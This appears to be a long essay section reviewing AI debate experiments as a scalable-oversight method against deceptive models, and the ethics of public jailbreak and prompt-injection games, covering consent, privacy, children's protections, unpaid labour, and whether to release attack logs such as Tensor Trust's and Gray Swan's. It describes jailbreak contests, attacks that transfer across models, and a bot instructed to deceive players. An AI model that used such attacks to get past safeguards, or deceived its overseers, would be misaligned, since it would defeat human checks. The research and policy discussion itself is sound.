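score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

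A judge who immediately says 50–50 and stops scores −1. Assigning 90% probability to the right answer scores −0.15 before the penalty, and assigning it 1% scores −6.6. In every format except human debate, the average judge would have scored higher by saying 50–50 at the start. Even in human debate, judges lost points through overconfidence. If they had reached the same verdicts but always said they were 84% sure, they would have scored roughly −0.75.

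The ten-point gap between human debate and one human adviser is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and the test treats all sessions as independent although the same few people took part in many of them. Michael and colleagues also added the adviser format partway through, when some participants had changed. They checked for such problems with partial controls, but the size of the gap remains uncertain.

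The analysis of judges' mistakes helps explain why debate might work. In 52% of the one-adviser sessions that judges got wrong, a dishonest adviser kept the key evidence from the judge, which an opponent in a debate can quote. But in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round. These percentages come from only about 25 mistakes in each format.

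GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. The AI results from 2023 are therefore a weak guide to debates between current models.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose claims about COVID-19 because people are more likely to have strong prior opinions about them than about an obscure science-fiction story. They screened 650 people and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, with reference sources to cite, and the judges could question the debaters.

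Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% afterwards. With one adviser, who was wrong about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with one adviser. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

This comparison depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. The study's detailed results imply that judges were right about 84% of the time after hearing a correct adviser and 37% after hearing an incorrect one. If the adviser is correct with probability *q*, and judges respond in the same way, their accuracy will be

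0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*)

This equals debate's 70.1% when *q* is about 0.70, so an adviser who was right more often than that would have helped these judges more than the debates did. The equivalent threshold for the human advisers in the reading experiment is roughly 86%. A 50–50 adviser reasonably represents a model that may be deceiving its supervisor, but debate also has to be compared with advice from models that are usually right.

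In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 participants question a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. The participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, though it improved accuracy when the model was wrong. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a gain of eight percentage points there would have raised overall accuracy by two. Participants saw no rebuttals, so this wasn't a full debate.

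The largest recent experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 human participants and used debates written by Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as safety concerns about "mirror life". About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

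In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). In the group with one adviser, it fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 judges, and with that many, a final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it. Across all three groups, accuracy among about 324 people rose from roughly 48% to 59%, which is clearly better than chance, though about two in five were still wrong.

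Voting helped more than discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when they gave more weight to more confident judges. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2% compared with 63.0%.

In these experiments, debate helped people more than an adviser who is wrong half the time, except when GPT-4 debated in 2023. The evidence that debate beats a good adviser is much weaker. Debate may work best when the debaters can quote a text that the judge can't see. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues note that without such a text, debate doesn't consistently beat letting judges answer directly.

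### Why debate has not become a mass game

These experiments produced hundreds of verdicts, compared with Gandalf's tens of millions of prompts and guesses. One reason is that debates take time. Judges in the COVID-19 study spent about 11 minutes on each session, or roughly 164 hours across all 896. A debate between people also needs three players to be available at about the same time. Michael and colleagues set aside hours each week when debaters could work together, and took nearly a year to get from first pilots to final results.

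Questions are also hard to supply. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists nine requirements for a good debate task. For instance, the organiser must know the answer but the judge must not, the false answer must be plausible, and a full proof must be too long to fit in the debate. A password game can generate a new secret instantly, but a debate question can't be reused with a judge who has seen the answer. Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story. A judge at home could also search for the story or ask a chatbot, and the organisers might not find out.

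Untrained players make the results difficult to interpret. An honest player may lose by missing the decisive evidence or win because the liar gives up easily, and neither result shows whether the game favours honesty or lies. Judges need skill as well. Barnes and Christiano found that online workers judged poorly, apparently because some were inattentive or reasoned badly, so they started using a screening test. To pass, people had to answer all five reasoning questions correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

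Finally, a simple program can't replace the judge's vote the way phrase matching replaces a referee in Tensor Trust. Software can compare the vote with a known answer, but a person still has to read the debate and cast the vote. Researchers also use language models as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way to label rewards for training without relying mainly on human judgment. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models, about 150 times as many as from people. But debate made some models more accurate and others less accurate, so these verdicts can't replace human ones.

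### What a public game could measure

The first of these obstacles is smaller than in 2018, because models can now write both sides of a debate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each side had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge could read the whole debate in about three minutes. A website could show one debate to hundreds of visitors without having to match players. To keep judges from looking up the answers, the organisers could commission new stories, keep them private and retire each one after use.

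Such a game could measure the gap in judges' accuracy between debate and a single adviser more precisely. An experiment needs about 250 independent sessions in each format, more than Michael and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 84% and 74%. The organisers should assign formats at random and vary how often the adviser is right.

A public game could also show whether some people are reliably better judges. The two best judges in the reading experiment were right in all 36 human debates they judged. If every judge had an 84% chance of being right in each debate, two judges chosen in advance would do this only about 0.2% of the time. But the researchers identified the pair afterwards as the best in the group, so luck may account for part of their record. With more judges, organisers could pick the best on one set of questions and test them on another.

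Testing the central claim requires a different game, in which people play the liar and win prizes for deceiving the judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a suitable measure, the agent score difference, which shows how much a procedure rewards telling the truth over deceiving. In a public game, organisers could calculate it by taking the average score of players arguing for true answers and subtracting the average score of those arguing for false ones. They should also report the difference separately for experienced players, since beginners may not have found the best lies yet.

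If practised liars regularly beat equally practised honest players, that would be strong evidence against debate. It would also be a bad sign if judges became less accurate as both sides improved, or if obfuscated arguments spread among players as successful attacks did in Tensor Trust. High average accuracy among judges would be much weaker evidence for debate, because most visitors would lie casually for a few minutes, while a model in training could practise against the judge millions of times.

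## Consent, ownership and release of the data

Before people play a public research game, they should know that the organisers will record what they type, who will use it, whether a company will train or sell a product with it, and whether anyone will publish it. They should also know whether they can withdraw their consent later. Organisers have differed widely in how much of this they explained.

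### What organisers told players

Toyer and colleagues printed Tensor Trust's full consent form in their paper. In the form, they told players that the game was part of a research project on prompt injection and that creating an account meant consenting to take part. They planned to publish everything players submitted, with timestamps and random ID numbers that would link each person's submissions. They asked players not to enter real passwords or anything else they wouldn't want made public. The site also stored IP addresses and browser versions to fix bugs and prevent abuse, but the researchers promised to keep these out of any public dataset.

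The form is short and readable, and players could reach it from every page. But it doesn't mention a minimum age or a way to withdraw. It also describes the purpose as research, although the researchers can do little to stop a company from training a product on the text once it is public. They planned to release the data at the end of the project, but the first part of the log came out in November 2023, while people were still playing.

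Whoever writes a sufficiently original text normally owns the copyright, so an organiser needs that person's permission to publish it. Entrants to LLMail-Inject gave Microsoft an irrevocable licence that explicitly covered commercial purposes. They therefore knew that a company might profit from their work, but they couldn't stop it later.

For HackAPrompt, Schulhoff and colleagues published a datasheet, a document that answers standard questions about how researchers made a dataset. It covers the dataset's contents, errors and upkeep, but omits the template's questions about players' consent and ethics review. The researchers told their sponsors before the contest that they intended to release the data openly.

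Dziemian and colleagues explain who received the data from Gray Swan's second competition, but the main text of their paper doesn't describe what participants agreed to. The first competition's rules restricted what participants could publish.

### When a game counts as research on people

The Common Rule is the main US regulation on research ethics. It applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply similar standards to their other research. The rule usually doesn't cover a company that funds its own research on players.

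The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with that person or by using private information that identifies them. Before launching Tensor Trust, Toyer and colleagues asked their university's research protection office whether they needed ethics approval, and the office said they didn't. The paper doesn't give the office's reasons, but a likely one is that the researchers were studying a language model and used the players' messages to learn about the model, not the players.

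This reasoning no longer holds when someone reuses the log to study the players. Chen and colleagues did this when they measured how people copied attacks and repaired their defences. The Common Rule exempts much research of this kind if the information is already public, or if the researcher records it without identifying anyone. One team can therefore publish a log from a study of a model, and another can use it to study people, without a full ethics review of either project. The players had agreed to help with research on AI systems, and nobody had to ask them about the second use. Copying attacks in a game isn't a sensitive subject, so the harm is probably slight. But a researcher could use a public log in the same way to study players' prejudices or mental health.

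Another exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", and one of the regulation's examples is "having the subjects play an online game". The participants must be adults who agree beforehand, and the activity must be brief, harmless and unlikely to offend or embarrass them. The researchers must also do one of three things: protect the participants' identities, make sure that disclosure wouldn't harm them, or obtain a limited ethics review. A few rounds of a password game should meet these conditions. A contest in provoking hateful replies might not, and an activity that people keep up for weeks might not count as brief.

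This exemption allows researchers to mislead participants about a study's purpose if they have agreed in advance to be misled or kept unaware. That would suit a test of whether people notice machines when they aren't looking for them. The organisers could tell participants beforehand that they would not learn the real purpose until the study ended.

### Hiding a partner's identity

In Human or Not, deception is part of the game. Players know that their partner may be a bot, so AI21 doesn't mislead them about the game's purpose by hiding whether it is one. The bots also gave false identities. Jannai and colleagues instructed one to persuade players that it came from the future and that the players were in great danger. An adult who understands the rules has accepted this kind of story.

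It is less clear that players had agreed to take part in research. Jannai and colleagues describe no consent form, ethics review or age check. They required no registration, to make it easy to start playing, but registration would have been a natural point at which to explain the study. A notice elsewhere on the website could have covered recording, but many players would never have opened it.

AI21 could have told players on a short screen before the first chat that it would keep and analyse their messages. The screen need not have revealed who was a bot, so it would have interfered very little with the experiment.

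### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as universities, whether or not a project counts as research on human subjects. It regulates personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Organisations based in the EU must follow it, and so must organisations elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. CISPA, one of the organisers of the SaTML contest, is in Germany and so is directly covered. An American university whose game is merely accessible from Europe may not be covered.

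Under the GDPR, an organiser needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the player's own interests don't outweigh. The organiser must also tell players what the data is for, who will receive it, how long it will be kept, and what rights they have. Tensor Trust's form covers the first two points but gives no retention period or list of rights. A request for consent must also be clearly distinguishable from other matters, so a single action that accepts both the research and the terms of use, as in Tensor Trust, might not be enough.

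The rules are stricter for information about health, religion, political opinions or sexuality, which players of a chat game may well reveal. Jannai and colleagues analysed 13,000 Human or Not conversations about religious beliefs, 400,000 about opinions and preferences, and 650,000 about personal relationships. AI21 didn't ask for names, which makes it harder to connect these conversations to anyone. But a player who typed a full name or social media handle to prove they were human could still be identifiable.

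### Children

A child can open a browser game without asking anyone. AI21 had no registration data for its game, so it couldn't know how many of the 1.5 million players were under 18. The game also put players into private chats with anonymous strangers, which is riskier for a child than a game where players ask a model for a password.

Children's legal protections depend partly on whether the organiser knows their ages. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires many commercial websites to get a parent's permission before collecting personal information from a child under 13. A site for a general audience has this duty only if its operator actually knows that a user is under 13. This gives organisers a reason not to ask players' ages, since they are then less likely to find out.

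Under the GDPR, when an online service relies on consent, children can give it without a parent from the age of 16, though a country can set a lower age, down to 13. The Common Rule normally requires both a parent's permission and the child's agreement. Its exemption for online games covers only adults, so a university that wants to use it has to exclude children.

Organisers could ask for a birth year before play begins, but a child can lie. Checking identity documents would work better, but the organiser would hold far more sensitive information than most of these games now collect. For a password game, asking for an age and collecting as little other data as possible seems a reasonable compromise. A game that connects strangers needs stronger checks, or should at least pair anyone who gives an age under 18 with bots instead of people.

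### Identifying players from what they write

Removing names and IP addresses doesn't make free text anonymous. A player may mention an employer, a home town or a username. If an ID number links all of that player's messages, one such clue can reveal who wrote them all.

The risk of being identified grows with the amount a person writes. Suppose one message in 1,000 contains a clue that would identify its author. The average attacker in the fuller Tensor Trust log made 128 attacks on other players, so the chance that at least one contains a clue is about 12% (1 − 0.999¹²⁸). For someone who made 1,000 attacks, it would be 63%. One in 1,000 is an assumption, but the most active players will be the easiest to identify whatever the true rate.

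Other players may be able to work out who sent an attack in the released data. Tensor Trust showed account owners the full text of attacks against them. An owner who remembers an unusual attack and knows who sent it could search for the text in the public log, find the sender's ID number, and read everything else that person submitted. Removing names from the text wouldn't prevent this.

In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for one holder but not for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the people in it. Toyer and colleagues had access to account records and IP addresses, so they could identify some players more easily than a stranger who downloads the log.

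Organisers have filtered their data in different ways. Toyer and colleagues searched the text for slurs and common names and removed them. Pfister and colleagues used a program to detect personal information in the data from Gandalf's randomised experiment, and removed the prompts it flagged. Such a program can catch a phone number but may miss a combination of details that identifies someone, such as an unusual job in a small town. Removing flagged prompts may also discard good attacks, because players often invent names and email addresses for a role-play.

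Schulhoff and colleagues published HackAPrompt's data as they had collected it, without reading all of it. The practice log has no player IDs, so it protects players better than the leaderboard log does.

### Withdrawing after publication

A player who regrets taking part can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to erase their data, and an organisation that has made the data public must take reasonable steps to tell others about the request. The GDPR makes an exception if erasure would seriously impair the research. The Common Rule lets people stop taking part at any time but doesn't generally require researchers to delete data they have already collected.

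Anonymity can make it harder for players to withdraw their data. To delete one player's messages, an organiser needs a record linking the player to an ID number. If the organiser destroys that record to protect privacy, it can no longer find the messages. To withdraw their prompts from HackAPrompt's practice log, a player would have to recognise them by their wording and then persuade the organisers that the prompts were the player's own.

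Organisers can let players delete their text for a fixed period before publication, perhaps the 30 days after the contest closes, and warn them at the start that they can't withdraw it later. Toyer and colleagues advised players not to enter anything private, which helps people who read the form carefully but not those who realise their mistake later.

### Disturbing material

The task largely determines whether players have to read harmful content. If the goal is to get a model to reveal a password or say a harmless phrase, players can practise an attack without producing anything dangerous. Pfister and colleagues argue that, for this reason, Gandalf doesn't expose its users to unsafe content. A jailbreak contest can't protect players in this way when the goal is a harmful reply.

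Players can also upset one another. In Human or Not, software screened every message and ended the chat if it flagged one from a player. Even so, Jannai and colleagues found 470,000 conversations in which players were rude or vulgar. Toyer and colleagues used an OpenAI tool to flag abusive text in Tensor Trust, reviewed some of the flagged messages by hand, and banned a few accounts for serious repeated abuse. They acknowledge that this moderation may have excluded attacks that depend on forbidden language.

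People who use the data later may need a warning too. Schulhoff and colleagues state in the datasheet that they know of inappropriate language in the HackAPrompt logs and haven't checked the logs in full. Organisers who have people review such logs should limit how much each person reads and let them skip categories of material.

### Unpaid work for a company

Players have spent at least 25 years in total on Gandalf, or 219,000 hours. Paying them $15 an hour would cost $3.3 million. Lakera sells protection against prompt attacks, so the game's log can be valuable to its business. Jannai and colleagues, all from AI21, write that what they learned from Human or Not can inform the design and training of AI.

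The wage comparison overstates what players gave up. Most played for fun and could leave at any time, and the companies paid for the website and the model's replies. A beginner's twentieth failed guess at a password is also worth far less than an expert's new attack. But a player who enjoys a game can reasonably object to undisclosed commercial use of their data.

Whether participants are paid depends more on how organisers recruit them than on what they do. Visitors to Jones and Bergen's Turing-test website in 2023 were unpaid, but participants in the 2024 study were paid for nearly the same task. Most entrants in prize contests are also unpaid, because only a few can win. HackAPrompt's datasheet has a question about how the people involved in collecting the data were compensated. Schulhoff and colleagues answered that they had collected the data automatically, and did not mention the players.

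### A player refuses to continue

The clearest public dispute about this arose in February 2025, when Anthropic invited people to attack a new defence for its Claude models. The challenge was about chemical weapons. According to VentureBeat, it had eight levels, and players had to find one jailbreak that beat them all. A well-known player who goes by Pliny the Liberator got about halfway, then reached the end because of a fault in the website. Anthropic fixed the fault and invited players to try again.

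Pliny refused to continue unless Anthropic published the data. In the Latent Space interview *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), Pliny accused the company of collecting a dataset from the community for free. Pliny argued that Anthropic depended on outsiders because its own staff couldn't explore every possible attack, and that those outsiders deserved at least to see the data they had jointly produced. By Pliny's account, Anthropic then added a cash reward but didn't release the data, so Pliny didn't rejoin.

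Others kept playing. Jan Leike of Anthropic estimated, in a post reproduced by The Decoder (2025), that participants had sent about 300,000 messages over 3,700 hours before someone passed all eight levels.

There is a strong case for Anthropic's decision not to release a full log, which could have contained working jailbreaks and the dangerous answers they produced. According to VentureBeat, such jailbreaks are especially worrying because they could let non-experts carry out complex scientific processes. Players also knew they were testing a company's defence and took part voluntarily.

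The cash reward dealt with only part of the complaint, because it could compensate a winner but gave nothing to the other players and didn't let outsiders study the results. Anthropic could have addressed more of the complaint by publishing the number of attempts, the general types of attack and the success rate for each, without the text of the attacks. Pliny was open to compromise, and told Latent Space that organisers could delay publication or withhold a dataset from a direct enemy.

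Pliny later worked with HackAPrompt's organisers on a set of challenges, on the condition that they publish the data, and says they did. Pliny could negotiate because the organisers wanted Pliny's name and skill, but an ordinary player can usually only accept the terms or leave.

### Open or restricted release

Organisers have made very different choices about publication:

| Game | What the organisers published | What they removed or kept back |
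|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust | Attacks, defences and the game's code | IP addresses, browser details, slurs, common names, and text that broke the rules |
| HackAPrompt | Both logs | Nothing from the collected text |
| Gandalf | 279,675 prompts from one experiment | Prompts with detected personal data, and most of the main game's log |
| Human or Not | Results and sample conversations | The full log |
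| Gray Swan, second competition | 95 attacks and the testing software | All other attacks |

Schulhoff and colleagues released everything, reasoning that jailbreaks were already easy to find online, that the contest's text was harmless, and that the data would alert developers to the problem. They therefore saw no need to give companies a period of private access first. Toyer and colleagues took a similar view of the jailbreaks in their paper, but warned the affected companies before publishing. They also released the program they used to clean the log, so others can check that step.

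The argument that attacks are already available was convincing in 2023 for simple tricks against models that are now obsolete. It is much weaker for a new attack on a model that companies still use. For example, the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's second competition also transferred well to every other model, so publishing them could have given criminals material they didn't have.

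Tensor Trust shows both the benefits and the risks of releasing data openly. Chen and colleagues needed the full log to find the near-misses that the game had scored as failures. But Yu and colleagues' program built stronger attacks from the players' attacks, and a criminal could use the same method on a real product.

Lakera published part of Gandalf's data under a responsible-use licence that bans people from attacking a system without its owner's consent. Pfister and colleagues argue that openness improves security in the long run because it lets others learn from weaknesses. The licence gives law-abiding companies a clear rule and gives Lakera grounds to complain if a company breaks it, but criminals can ignore it.

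Gray Swan restricted its data much more tightly. The 95 published attacks are about 1% of the 8,648 that succeeded. Participating developers received some of the data, while the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received all of it. Dziemian and colleagues also described the most widely effective attack templates only in general terms, to prevent misuse. However, anyone can use the testing software with their own attacks.

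This policy keeps most working attacks away from criminals and gives two government bodies a way to check the results. It also favours developers that are already partners, because a small company outside the group can't train its defences on the full data. The public attacks all target Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, so people who build products on Qwen are the most exposed, although an attacker could also download that model and search for attacks privately.

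Waiting to publish attacks until developers replace the tested models would reduce the danger, but not remove it. More than 400 of the attacks in Gray Swan's second benchmark still worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. An organiser should therefore test old attacks on current models before publishing them.

Much of the data's scientific value doesn't depend on the wording of the attacks. Gray Swan could publish a table with one row per attempt, giving a random player number, the model, the scenario, the approximate time and the result. Outsiders could then recalculate the success rates, measure how much a few players affected them, and work out what total the 12.7% in the first competition was based on. They couldn't check whether the judges had labelled each attempt correctly, so some independent researchers would still need supervised access to the text. But the table would give criminals no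 attacks to copy and would reveal much less about the players than their messages do.
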